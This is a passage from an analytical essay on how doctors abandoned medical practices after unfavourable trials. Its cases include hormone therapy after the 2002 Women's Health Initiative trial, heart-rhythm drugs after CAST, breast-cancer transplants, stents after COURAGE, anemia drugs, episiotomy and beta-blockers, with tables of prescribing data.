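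Doctors had some good reasons for this. The 2002 trial studied healthy women and found more breast cancer and strokes among those taking hormones. Starting hormones is also a yes-or-no decision, so when the benefits and harms are nearly balanced, a modest change in the evidence can reverse it.

Publicity is another possible reason. *Changes in newspaper coverage about hormone therapy* (2006) examined 663 articles from 26 American newspapers. The average number of articles in the month of the 2002 report was at least eight times the number in any earlier period, including the one around HERS. Articles also named specific harms more often than in 1998. Since the 2002 trial had both more relevant evidence and far more publicity, the comparison with HERS cannot show which mattered more.

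### The combined pill and estrogen alone

Four sets of American data show how use of each treatment changed before the trial of estrogen alone reported in 2004.

| Data | Period | Combined therapy | Estrogen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail pharmacies | First half of 2002 to first half of 2003 | −66% (Prempro) | −33% (Premarin) |
| Five health plans | Before July 2002 to December 2002 | −46% | −28% |
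| Visits to doctors | 2001 to 2003 | −44% | −35% |
| Household survey | 2001–02 to 2003–04 | −65% | −35% |

The pharmacy figures come from *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy*. They do not separate the treatments perfectly, because a woman with a uterus can take Premarin and a progestin as two pills. Some of the fall in Premarin may therefore have been a fall in combined therapy.

The health-plan study avoids much of this problem because it tracked which drugs each woman received. Diana Buist and colleagues examined pharmacy records for 169,586 women aged 40 to 80. The share taking combined therapy fell from 14.6 to 7.9 percent, and the share taking estrogen alone from 12.6 to 9.1 percent. All these women had insurance, and some plans may have influenced their decisions. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, describes one health plan that wrote to members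 on combined therapy, suggesting that they stop or talk to their doctor. Letters like that would widen the difference between the two declines even if women had not distinguished between the treatments on their own.

*Changes in U.S. prescribing patterns of menopausal hormone therapy, 2001-2003* (2006) gives the least support to the idea that people distinguished between the treatments. In national samples of visits to doctors' offices and hospital outpatient departments, it found no significant difference between the declines in the two treatments after adjusting for patient and doctor characteristics. But nearly three quarters of these visits were for estrogen alone, compared with a little under half of the users in the health plans, so the two studies may have classified treatments differently. In San Francisco, use also fell about as fast among women who had had a hysterectomy as among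 other women, and most women who had had one would have been taking estrogen alone.

The last row of the table combines two sets of estimates from Yang and Toriola (2024), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women*. They used a federal health survey in which interviewers visit people at home, ask what medicines they have taken in the past month, and look at the containers. Multiplying the share of women on hormones by the share of those women on each treatment gives the declines of 65 and 35 percent. These declines agree with the pharmacy figures, but each survey round includes few women on combined therapy, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

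The data suggest that the combined pill lost more users in the first year or two, as expected if people were responding to the evidence. Use of vaginal products, which treat dryness, rose slightly. A general fear of estrogen would probably have reduced their use too.

Prescriptions for estrogen alone fell while its own trial was still running. Buist and colleagues could not tell whether women and doctors had misunderstood the 2002 result, which concerned the combined pill, or had decided that it applied to estrogen alone too. Applying it was partly reasonable, because the belief that estrogen alone protects the heart came from the same kind of observational studies as the belief about the combined pill. Once a trial had contradicted those studies on the combined pill, doctors had less reason to trust them on estrogen alone. This reasoning applies to healthy women who took estrogen for prevention,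 but not to women who took it for hot flashes, and the records do not separate the two groups.

### Younger women and women with hot flashes

The trials were least informative about younger women, so if prescribing followed the evidence closely, it should have fallen most among older women. Yang and Toriola estimated the percentage of postmenopausal women in each age group who used hormones.

| Age | 1999–2000 | 2001–02 | 2003–04 | 2005–06 | 2007–08 | 2009–10 |
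|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 52 | 32.9 | 26.2 | 20.0 | 26.8 | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| 52 to 64 | 35.9 | 38.5 | 21.8 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 65 and over | 14.9 | 23.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| All | 26.9 | 29.5 | 16.2 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 6.7 |

Between 2001–02 and 2003–04, use fell by 59 percent among women aged 65 and over, by 43 percent among those aged 52 to 64, and by 24 percent among the youngest group. This order matches what the evidence would suggest. However, the change in the youngest group could easily be due to chance, and the survey questioned different women each time. The 2001–02 round also includes some months after the trial stopped, which makes the fall look smaller.

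In other records, use fell most among the younger women. In a pharmacy database covering about 340,000 women aged 55 and over each month, the largest fall was among those aged 55 to 64, from 18 to 11 percent. *Differences in Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use among Women in Germany* compared surveys from 1997–99 and 2003–04. Use fell by 64 percent among women in their forties and by 41 percent among those in their fifties, but by only 9 percent among those in their sixties. Many of the older German women had probably stopped too, although these figures appear to show the opposite of what the trial would justify. Many of those in their sixties at the second survey had been in their fifties at the first, when 36 percent of that age group used hormones, and only 18.5 percent of women in their sixties did so in 2003–04. Other research, including the British Million Women Study of 2003, may also have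 affected use in Germany.

Better evidence of overreach comes from an American study, summarized in the Australasian Menopause Society's *Misinterpretation of WHI results decreased use of hormones* (2019), that questioned the same 3,018 women about once a year for up to 17 years. After the 2002 report, the share of non-users who started hormones between visits fell from 8.6 to 2.8 percent, and the share of users who continued fell from 84 to 62 percent. Both figures also fell among younger women and among women with more hot flashes, who had the most to gain. In Norway, the share of women starting hormones also fell between 2002 and 2004. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it then stayed near 5 percent until 2010, although daily hot flashes became much more common as the women aged.

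The Society's claim that these women went without relief needlessly is too strong for some of them. The combined pill's risks of breast cancer and blood clots also mattered to women in their fifties, and a woman with mild hot flashes could reasonably decide that relief was not worth even a small risk. Among women with severe symptoms, prescribing does seem to have fallen more than the trial justified. This does not show that they or their doctors were imitating anyone, because fear of the drugs would have had the same effect.

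After 2002, far fewer of the women who started hormones said they wanted to prevent heart disease or osteoporosis, as one would expect from the new evidence and warnings. Women who stopped were much more likely than before to cite media reports and advice from a doctor or other health professional as reasons.

### Doctors who stopped prescribing without changing their minds

Prescribing fell even though many of the doctors who had prescribed hormones did not accept the trial's result. Obstetricians and gynecologists had written more than 70 percent of hormone prescriptions. *A survey of obstetrician-gynecologists concerning practice patterns and attitudes toward hormone therapy* reports on questionnaires sent to 2,500 of them in November 2003, to which only 705 replied. Most respondents who had finished their training before 1995 were not convinced by the trial and disagreed with the decision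 to stop it. Doctors with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites five further studies, published between 2006 and 2009, in which about half of gynecologists remained unpersuaded.

Gynecologists had firm opinions about hormone therapy and kept them after a very large trial. This is hard to reconcile with a cascade, which should have left them easy to persuade. In 1998, *Attitudes of obstetricians and gynecologists toward hormone replacement therapy* found that they knew the research on heart disease and bone loss well and were aware that studies of breast cancer had conflicting results. Either they had drawn their own conclusions from the studies or they had another reason for confidence, such as seeing how well hormones relieved their patients' symptoms.

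So many gynecologists were unpersuaded that some of the fall must have come from patients, other doctors, or pressure on doctors to conform. In *After the Women's Health Initiative*, Schonberg, Davis and Wee (2005) surveyed 204 women from one academic practice who were taking hormones in July 2002. A year later, 94 percent had heard of the trial and 70 percent had stopped taking hormones. Women on combined therapy were 37 percent more likely to stop than those on estrogen alone, so patients distinguished somewhat between the treatments.

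Few doctors seem to have known what the trial found. MDedge, a medical news service, reported on a 2004 survey sent to all primary care doctors in Florida. Only 28 percent of their answers about the trial's results were correct, and 67 percent greatly overstated the risks and benefits. Gynecologists did better than internists and family doctors. Doctors who greatly overestimate a risk will stop prescribing to some patients they would otherwise have treated. So even if the trial caused the fall in prescribing, many doctors were responding to a summary or a headline rather than to the trial's figures.

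*Spillover Effects of Drug Safety Warnings on Health Behavior* (Daysal and Orsini, 2012) reports that use among women aged 60 and over fell by more than half, and by similar proportions among more and less educated women. If women had mostly read and weighed the research themselves, the more educated should have responded more. The similar response makes more sense if both groups heard the same simple message from the news or from doctors.

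The episode also made some women doubt other medical advice. In Schonberg and colleagues' survey, 26 percent of those who had heard of the trial said they had lost trust in medical recommendations generally, and 34 percent were less willing to take new drugs to prevent heart disease. This could happen if people realized that expert agreement was weaker evidence than they had thought, because experts had copied one another or relied on biased studies. Behaviour changed much less. Daysal and Orsini compared women with men of the same age and found that women became about 1 percent less likely to have an annual checkup.

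Hormone use fell in every region after the trial, by 25 to 42 percent, but large differences between regions remained. Before the trial, 19 percent of women aged 55 and over in the region around Texas filled prescriptions for hormones, compared with 6 percent in the mid-Atlantic states. Doctors everywhere got the same trial results, which could lower use across the country without removing whatever had made the regions different, such as local custom or what patients wanted.

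### News, warnings and advertising

Newspaper coverage probably added to the fall in hormone use, but it does not account for all of it. Researchers estimated how many articles about the harms found in the trial an average household in each area could have seen in July 2002, and compared this with hormone use among 327,144 women who had mammograms. Where households could have seen at least three articles, use fell from 45 to 27 percent, a relative fall of 40 percent. Where they could have seen less than one, use fell from 43 to 31 percent, a relative fall of 28 percent. Rural areas had less coverage, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between urban and rural areas. Women in areas with few articles could also have heard the news on television or from their doctors, so the 28 percent fall is not an estimate of how much use would have dropped without any publicity.

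Official warnings came too late to cause the first decline in the use of estrogen alone. Wyeth changed the label on the combined pill in August 2002, according to OBG Management (2003), a journal for gynecologists. The boxed warning, the most prominent kind, followed in January 2003. Wyeth announced it for Premarin as well as for the combined products in a letter to health professionals, *FDA Approves Prescribing Information for Postmenopausal Hormone Therapies* (2003). By then, use of estrogen alone had fallen by 28 percent in the five health plans. The warning may have helped to keep prescribing low afterwards, and it applied the trial's findings to products that the trial had not tested. The FDA (2003) asked all manufacturers to update their labels because it believed that all estrogen and progestin products had similar risks. If doctors overgeneralized, the FDA did too, though it had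 reason to be cautious while the estrogen trial was still running.

Revised guidelines also came mainly after the first fall in prescribing. They recommended the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time, which would tend to reduce use for years. The FDA gave similar advice in January 2003 but acknowledged that nobody knew whether a lower dose was safer.

The effect of drug promotion is harder to separate from that of the trial. *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm* (2004) found that companies spent $71 million promoting hormone therapy in the three months before the trial's report, or about $350 a year for every American doctor. By the first quarter of 2003, promotional spending had fallen by 37 percent and prescriptions by 32 percent. Advertising to the public had stopped, and promotional spending on standard-dose Prempro had fallen by 61 percent.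 Prescriptions kept falling and were down 43 percent after 18 months, according to AHRQ's *Marketing and prescribing of hormone replacement therapy declined substantially*.

Companies presumably cut their promotional spending partly because the trial had made the drugs harder to sell, but the cut could still have deepened the fall in prescriptions. When promotion of a new low-dose version of Prempro later increased, its prescriptions rose modestly. But the cut cannot have been the main cause of the sudden early drop. In the pharmacy database of women aged 55 and over, the share filling hormone prescriptions fell by a quarter within three months, and doctors who hear less from sales representatives have no obvious reason to change their prescribing so quickly.

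### How long the fall lasted

Hormone use kept falling for the rest of the decade. Sprague, Trentham‐Dietz and Cronin used the same federal survey as Yang and Toriola but counted only hormones taken by mouth, among 10,107 women aged 40 and over. The share using them fell from 22.4 percent in 1999–2000 to 11.9 percent in 2003–04 and 4.7 percent in 2009–10. *Evolution of postmenopausal hormone therapy between 2002 and 2009* (2012) found a similar decline in insurance claims, which had dropped by about 30 percent by the end of 2002 and by more than 70 percent by 2009.

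Such a long decline might suggest that fear was still spreading, but a single change in habits could have produced most of it. Suppose that a share s of non-users start hormones each year and a share d of users stop. The proportion of women using hormones then settles at

s/(s + d).

In the study that followed 3,018 women, the yearly rate of starting (s) was about 0.086 and the rate of stopping (d) about 0.16 before the trial, if the changes between visits approximate yearly rates. At those rates, use would settle at 35 percent. After the trial, s was 0.028 and d was 0.38, so use would fall to 17 percent after two years and 10 percent after four, and eventually settle at about 7 percent. This roughly matches the path in the federal survey, even though the calculation holds both rates constant after 2002. However, the women in the study were younger than those in the survey, and pharmacy records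 suggest that women stopped and started more often than these rates imply.

Hormone prescribing did not recover before 2010. If doctors had stopped prescribing simply because other doctors had, in a new cascade away from hormones, the 2004 results for estrogen alone and the later analyses of younger women might have reversed the trend. The continued low prescribing therefore counts against such a cascade, but it does not show that doctors were following the evidence, because lasting fear, boxed warnings and revised guidelines could also have kept prescribing low.

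The difference between the two treatments did not last. In Sprague and colleagues' data, use of estrogen alone fell from 13.3 to 2.7 percent of women between 1999–2000 and 2009–10, and use of combined therapy fell from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. Both fell by about 80 percent, even though the trials had found a better balance of risks and benefits for estrogen alone. Neither trial supported taking hormones to protect a healthy woman's heart, so a large fall in both makes sense. But if doctors and women had followed the evidence closely, more women should have kept taking estrogen alone to relieve symptoms.

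Doctors who continued to prescribe became more cautious. Between 2002 and 2009, the share of claims for low-dose pills rose fourfold and the share for low-dose patches tenfold, though together they still made up only about a quarter of all claims in 2009. No large trial had shown that low doses were safer, so doctors were again going beyond the evidence, this time to keep treating women rather than to stop.

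### Sales of heart-rhythm drugs after CAST

The response to CAST in 1989 was much narrower. Encainide and flecainide belong to class IC, a small group within the class I heart-rhythm drugs, which also include older drugs such as quinidine. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) used two marketing surveys to track sales and found that sales of class IC drugs fell by 75 percent after CAST. Prescription sales of class I drugs as a whole fell by 12 percent in the following year, compared with 3 to 4 percent a year before the trial.

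The decline in class IC drugs could explain the whole 12 percent fall in total sales, without any new distrust of the older drugs. Class IC drugs peaked at 20 percent of the market in early 1989, and losing three quarters of that share would by itself reduce total sales by about 15 percent. Because the actual fall was smaller, doctors may have moved some patients from the two implicated drugs to older ones. This arithmetic is rough because it combines a quarterly peak with yearly sales, but it makes a general move away from heart-rhythm drugs unlikely.

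Doctors arguably should have been more suspicious of the older drugs, because CAST had undermined the main reason for giving any of them to heart-attack survivors with mild rhythm disturbances. Yet class I drugs remained the most commonly prescribed heart-rhythm drugs in the United States until 2000, according to AHRQ's *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*. Many of these prescriptions were for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the upper part of the heart that CAST had not studied, so the national figures do not show how many doctors were still giving the drugs to heart-attack survivors with mild disturbances.

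Records from Italy are better for this purpose because they cover only heart-attack patients. Avanzini examined prescriptions for 38,072 patients who had joined large trials at about three quarters of the country's coronary care units. Flecainide disappeared from these prescriptions after CAST. The share of patients discharged on a class I or class III drug fell from 11.9 percent in 1984–85 to 5.8 percent in 1991–94. The decline spans the years before and after CAST, so the trial may not have caused all of it. Units that take part in research may also respond to trials more quickly than others.

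Doctors kept using class IC drugs where CAST had not shown harm. After the trial, Naccarella, Palmieri and colleagues surveyed specialist centres in Europe and the United States (*Differences in the treatment of patients with ventricular arrhythmias*). The centres used these drugs mainly for rhythm disturbances that begin in the upper part of the heart, and rarely for those that begin in the lower chambers. We would expect this pattern if specialists had paid attention to which patients the trial had included.

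The causes of the decline are at least as hard to separate here as they are for hormones. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the news coverage, the new labels and the notices to doctors and pharmacies all came at about the same time. Frightened patients called their doctors in 1989, as many women probably did in 2002. Yet sales of the other class I drugs seem to have held up, so public alarm does not always spread to related treatments. One difference may be that doctors could replace encainide with another drug for the same purpose, while women who had lost confidence in hormones could stop taking them.

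## Practices that ended quickly and practices that did not

Hormone therapy and the heart-rhythm drugs tested in CAST each lost many users within a year or two of a single trial. Many other practices have declined much more slowly after failing a trial, so the speed of these two declines may be a clue to why doctors had believed in the treatments.

### How often established practices fail a new test

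Between 2001 and 2010, 27 percent of the original articles in one leading medical journal re-examined an established practice, and 40 percent of those found evidence for reversing it. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) cites these figures from an earlier review.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues made a larger count in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019). They searched JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 articles reporting randomized trials of a medical practice. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices and 1,229 in which an established practice did well or the result was inconclusive. In the remaining 415, an established practice did no better than an older or lesser alternative. They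 dropped 19 because reviews of the wider evidence contradicted the trial, which left 396 reversals.

Those 396 reversals are 13 percent of all the trials but 24 percent of the trials that tested an established practice. The 24 percent figure is more comparable to the earlier review's 40 percent, although that review covered a different period and also counted studies that were not randomized trials.

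Neither figure is the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers tend to re-test the practices they doubt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices are useless, and researchers re-test 60 of the useless ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. Of the 150 they test, 40 percent fail, although only 10 percent of all practices are useless. Journals may widen this gap if they prefer to publish surprising results.

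The results are very different for treatments in general. According to The New York Times' *Why doctors offer treatments that may not help* (2019), the British Medical Journal assessed thousands of treatments and found evidence of some benefit for just over 40 percent. It classed only 3 percent as ineffective or harmful and another 6 percent as unlikely to help. The true share of useless treatments could be much higher than 3 percent, because that figure leaves out any that nobody has tested properly.

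The 2019 review also counted some weak results as reversals. In one trial, researchers offered yearly mammograms to women in their forties, and the relative risk of death from breast cancer was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04. The estimate suggested a worthwhile benefit, but the review counted the trial as a reversal because the interval included 1. Another reversal, involving a sleeping pill, was based on a trial with 46 participants. Reviews of the wider evidence confirmed 53 percent of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 28 percent. The rest had no such review.

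These counts also don't show whether or when doctors stopped using a practice. Hormone therapy is on the list because of a 2013 article, published more than ten years after prescriptions collapsed. To learn how doctors respond, researchers have to follow one practice at a time. David Howard, a health economist at Emory University, took part in several such studies.

### Transplants for breast cancer

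In the 1990s, thousands of American women with breast cancer had high-dose chemotherapy with a stem-cell transplant. Doctors collected stem cells from a woman's blood or bone marrow, gave her enough chemotherapy to destroy the marrow, and then returned the cells so that the marrow could recover. They thought the higher dose might kill cancer that ordinary doses left behind.

The evidence for transplants was weak. The first support came from studies that reported how often tumours responded but had no comparison groups, according to *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010), a draft of a study published the next year. In 1993 the oncologist William Peters and colleagues reported better results with transplants than in earlier patients who had not had them. A South African team reported in 1995 that women in a randomized trial lived longer with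 transplants. Reviewers for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, kept concluding that the benefit was unproven. Many insurers refused to pay, patients sued them, and 11 states eventually required coverage.

Because women could get a transplant outside a trial, few were willing to have their treatment assigned at random. CancerNetwork reported in 1999 that American doctors had performed some 12,000 transplants for breast cancer, only about 1,000 of them in trials.

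In April 1999 the American Society of Clinical Oncology released summaries of five trials. The National Cancer Institute's *Interim Results of Large Trials of High-Dose Chemotherapy* reports that four found no significant difference in survival between transplants and standard treatment. The fifth, from South Africa, favoured transplants. An investigation later found that its lead researcher had invented the data for both this trial and the one in 1995.

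Hospitals reported 3,108 of these transplants to an international registry in 1998, 1,363 in the year after the results, and 76 in 2002, according to Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2011). The true numbers were higher, because the registry received reports of only about 60 percent of such transplants in the United States, but the decline is clear.

The trials may not have started the decline in transplants, since monthly numbers peaked in March 1998, more than a year before the 1999 results. The draft suggests that doctors were reacting to a Dutch trial that found no benefit, but that trial appeared in August 1998, five months after the peak. The decline became much steeper in 1999, however, and more hospitals began to give up the procedure that May.

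Experts did not tell doctors to stop. The American Cancer Society said there was too little evidence to judge the treatment and called for more analysis. One specialist told CancerNetwork that a single study seldom settles such an important question, and noted that one of the American trials had analysed only 184 patients. Peters added that doctors had needed 144 trials with 77,000 women to establish the value of ordinary chemotherapy after breast surgery.

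Patients and the doctors who referred them seem to have played a large part in the decision to abandon transplants. The average hospital went from 1.6 transplants a month two years before it stopped to about 0.6 in the last month. If hospitals had made the decision, each would have performed transplants at a steady rate and then stopped. Insurers had little influence on the decline, since hospitals gave up transplants at similar rates in states that required coverage and states that did not, and Aetna kept paying until May 2000.

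We would expect this rapid fall if a practice had weak support and several randomized trials then contradicted it. A cascade could also have ended this way, but it should have ended sooner, because the insurers' reviewers had been publishing their doubts for years. Those doubts may have had so little effect partly because the reviewers offered no new data. Patients could also suspect insurers of looking for a reason not to pay.

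### Stents for stable angina

Stable angina is chest pain that comes on with exertion because the heart's arteries have narrowed. Doctors can treat it with medicine and changes in diet and exercise, or a cardiologist can perform balloon angioplasty, usually leaving a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. In COURAGE, a trial sponsored by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, researchers randomly assigned 2,287 patients to medicine alone or medicine plus angioplasty. They reported in April 2007 that angioplasty had not reduced deaths or heart attacks. It relieved symptoms sooner, but after three years quality of life was the same in both groups.

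In *Comparative Effectiveness Research, COURAGE, and Technological Abandonment*, Howard and Shen (2011) found only a moderate decline in the number of percutaneous coronary interventions after the COURAGE trial. Many patients with stable angina continued to have the procedure, even though the paper quotes a description of the trial's results as news that "shook the world of cardiology".

The clearest figures cited come from ten hospitals in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. The total number of procedures fell by 16 percent, and the share for stable angina fell from 21 to 16 percent. Procedures for stable angina therefore fell by about 36 percent, compared with about 11 percent for other patients. Some of the decline may have been unrelated to COURAGE, because a conference paper in September 2006 had raised doubts about the safety of a common type of stent, temporarily reducing demand among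 all kinds of patients.

Continued use can be consistent with a trial's results. After COURAGE, relief of symptoms remained a reason to use a stent, and both patient and doctor can tell whether the pain goes away. A later study of about 145,000 procedures for stable angina at American hospitals in 2009 and 2010 classed half as appropriate, 38 percent as uncertain and 12 percent as inappropriate.

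Many cardiologists blamed money for the slow response, but Howard and Shen's findings did not support this explanation. In 2011 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid a doctor $873 for inserting a stent and about $54 for an office visit to manage medicines. William Boden, who led COURAGE, predicted that payment would continue to drive practice. If payment was the reason, use should have fallen most where cardiologists earned a salary. Howard and Shen instead found a larger fall in ordinary American hospitals, where cardiologists usually earned more by doing more procedures, than in Veterans Administration hospitals or in England, where they did not. For-profit hospitals responded no differently from others.

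England is difficult to compare because its cardiologists used stents less to begin with and had waiting lists, so a fall in demand could have shortened the wait without reducing the number of procedures. The average wait for patients in the stable group did fall, from 53 days in 2006 to 37 in 2008. But it fell by about as much for patients with heart attacks or unstable angina, so the reason may instead be that hospitals were able to treat more people.

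The way cardiologists work may have mattered more. A cardiologist threads a tube into the patient's arteries to see the narrowing. Once the tube is in, treating the narrowing takes little extra effort, and the patient has little chance to consider the alternative.

### Anemia drugs

Patients with chronic kidney disease often have anemia, a shortage of the red blood cells that carry oxygen. The drugs epoetin and darbepoetin make the bone marrow produce more of these cells. Doctors once hoped that patients would do better if the drugs brought their hemoglobin, the protein that carries the oxygen, close to a normal level. Trials in 1998 and 2006 raised doubts about whether this was safe. In October 2009 a large placebo-controlled trial called TREAT reported that aiming for a high hemoglobin level with darbepoetin did not prevent deaths or heart and kidney problems, and that it caused more strokes.

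Use of the drugs was already falling before TREAT. Among kidney patients with commercial insurance, the share on darbepoetin fell from 12 to 8 percent between January 2007 and September 2009, and the share on epoetin from 16 to 10 percent. *Uptake of evidence by physicians* (Vu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared the trends before and after TREAT to see how the trial changed them. The table gives the monthly change in the percentage of patients on each drug, in percentage points, adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

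| Insurance | Darbepoetin before TREAT | Darbepoetin after TREAT | Epoetin before TREAT | Epoetin after TREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| Medicare Advantage (private plans) | −0.13 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Traditional Medicare | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

After TREAT, use of epoetin, which the trial had not tested, fell faster than before. The decline in use of darbepoetin, the drug in the trial, slowed in two groups and hardly changed in the third. The two drugs work in the same way, so doctors had good reason to apply the result to both, but that does not explain why they cut back less on darbepoetin. Use of neither drug dropped suddenly after the trial, and in traditional Medicare use rose slightly at first.

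Darbepoetin use fell suddenly after June 2011, when the FDA strengthened its warning and advised doctors to use the lowest dose that would reduce the need for transfusions. The immediate drop was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of average use. The FDA was responding to evidence that had been public for 20 months. The warning may have reached doctors who had missed the trial, or it may have made doctors worry about the consequences of ignoring it.

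Three earlier trials had already raised concerns by the time TREAT was published in 2009, so many of the doctors who were willing to change had probably done so. A practice can lose much of its support gradually over several unfavourable trials, without any one of them causing a sudden drop.

### Episiotomy and heart catheters

Episiotomy is a cut that enlarges the vaginal opening during childbirth. From 1984 onward, randomized trials found that making the cut routinely did not help mothers or babies. Howard (2014), in *Inertia in physicians practice patterns*, tracked its use in Pennsylvania among vaginal births without instruments such as forceps. Doctors still made the cut in 42 percent of these births in 1994 and in 12 percent in 2010.

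Obstetricians received no extra payment for episiotomies, so money can't explain the delay, and they needed no new equipment or training to stop. Howard attributes part of the delay to older doctors who held on to their beliefs. In 2000, doctors who had entered practice by 1994 performed episiotomies in 30 percent of births, compared with 23 percent for those who had entered between 1995 and 1998. In 2010, the rates for these two groups were 13 and 10 percent, and the rate for the newest doctors was 5 percent.

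But older doctors also changed a great deal. Everyone practising in 1994 belonged to the older group, whose rate fell from 42 percent that year to 13 percent in 2010. The rate for all doctors in 2010 was 12 percent, so younger doctors directly lowered the overall rate by only about one point. Some of the older group's decline may have come from retirements, if the doctors who retired had been the most inclined to make the cut. Younger doctors may also have influenced the older ones they worked with.

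A pulmonary artery catheter is a thin tube that doctors pass through the heart to measure pressure during and after surgery. *Does Bad News Travel Faster?* (Berez, David and colleagues, 2018) reports that after research indicated the device was ineffective, heart surgeons changed how often they used it in response to new colleagues who had just finished specialist training. The surgeons may have been learning from colleagues who knew the latest research, or simply conforming.

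Episiotomy is hard to explain as an information cascade. It was a yes-or-no decision with little research behind it, so a cascade should have ended with the first good trials. Instead, the practice declined over decades, much as tonsillectomy persisted despite criticism.

### The Women's Health Initiative's diet trial

The Women's Health Initiative also ran a diet trial, which is useful to compare with its hormone trials because it had the same sponsor, the same clinics and a great deal of publicity. The researchers randomly assigned almost 49,000 women either to a programme that taught them to eat less fat or to their usual diet. In February 2006 they reported that, after about eight years, the programme had not significantly reduced breast cancer, colorectal cancer or heart disease.

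Official advice on fat intake barely changed. The 2005 federal dietary guidelines recommended that adults get 20 to 35 percent of their calories from fat, and the 2010 edition kept the same range.

The advice to eat less fat survived the trial for fair reasons. Most women in the programme never reached the target of getting 20 percent of their calories from fat, so the two diets differed less than planned. Breast cancer was 9 percent less common in the low-fat group, with a confidence interval from 17 percent less to 1 percent more, so a modest benefit remained possible. By 2006 many nutrition researchers also thought that the kind of fat mattered more than the amount, which the trial was not designed to test. Most importantly, the trial gave nobody a reason to fear a low-fat diet, and a merely disappointing result was evidently not enough to overturn the advice, even with a prominent sponsor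 and wide coverage.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Doctors have given them to most heart-attack survivors since the early 1980s, when placebo-controlled trials found that they reduced deaths. Those trials were much stronger evidence than doctors had for hormones or transplants. But doctors now usually reopen the blocked artery within hours and prescribe statins and other drugs, so beta-blockers may prevent fewer deaths than they did then.

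The doubt concerns patients whose hearts still pump well. Cardiologists measure this by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat. A value of 50 percent or more is normal, and 40 to 49 percent is mildly reduced. The table gives the main results for patients who started or continued a beta-blocker soon after a heart attack, compared with patients who took none. *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (Munkhaugen, Atar, Bakken and colleagues, 2026) reports the single trials, and *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) reports the pooled result.

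| Study | Patients | Ejection fraction | Hazard ratio for main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 5,020 | Normal | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT (2025) | 8,438 | Normal or mildly reduced | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | 5,574 | Normal or mildly reduced | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |
| Five trials pooled (2025) | 17,801 | Normal | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |

REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK appeared at almost the same time and seemed to disagree. Their results differ by about 1.9 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 18, and they also counted different outcomes. A doctor who had read only one of them could have been misled. The pooled analysis makes a large benefit from beta-blockers unlikely for patients with normal heart function. A separate pooled analysis suggested that the drugs do help when function is mildly reduced.

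Other trials asked whether patients who had taken the drugs for a year or more could stop. In the French ABYSS trial, the risk of the main outcome was 16 percent higher among those who stopped, mostly because they went to hospital more often for heart problems. They did not have more heart attacks or die more often. A Korean trial of 2,540 low-risk patients was more favourable to stopping, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Stopping Beta-Blockers After Heart Attack is Safe for Low-Risk Patients* (2026). Over about three and a half years, 7.2 percent of those who stopped died, had another heart attack or went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 9 percent of those who continued.

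Guidelines have changed slowly and in different directions. American guidelines issued in 2025, after REDUCE-AMI but before REBOOT, still gave beta-blockers their strongest recommendation for all heart-attack patients. European guidelines gave a weaker recommendation when heart function was not clearly reduced. *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* (Chapman, 2025) reports that Australia's 2025 guideline distinguished between patients by heart function. In January 2026, *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026), an analysis of REBOOT, still described current guidelines as recommending the drugs regardless of heart function.

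Beta-blocker prescribing had not visibly changed by the end of 2024. The European Society of Cardiology's *Euroheart Report 2025* (2025), which draws on almost 400,000 hospital admissions for heart attack between 2022 and 2024, describes the use of beta-blockers after the type of heart attack that usually involves a fully blocked artery as "high and stable over the years". These records end in the year REDUCE-AMI and ABYSS appeared, before the larger trials of 2025.

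So far, this is a reasonable response to mixed evidence about a practice with strong original support. The drugs are cheap and fairly safe, so patients lose little while doctors wait for more trials. Stopping the drugs for everyone could do more harm, because patients with weaker hearts still benefit from them.

### Harm and lack of benefit

One might expect a finding of harm to change practice faster than a finding that a treatment is useless. The table compares several of these cases and adds three from Howard and colleagues' 2010 draft. The periods and starting points vary, so only large differences mean much.

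| Practice | Evidence against it | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for breast cancer | No longer survival | Down 98% in four years |
| Calcium channel blockers after a heart attack | Studies linked them to harm | Down about 75% from peak in three years |
| Breathing therapy for chronic lung disease | Trial questioned its value | Down about 50% in three years |
| Stents for stable angina (ten hospitals) | No fewer deaths or heart attacks | Down about 36% |
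| Doxazosin for high blood pressure | More heart and circulation problems | Down 22% from peak in three years |
| Episiotomy (Pennsylvania) | No benefit from routine use | Down 71% in 16 years |

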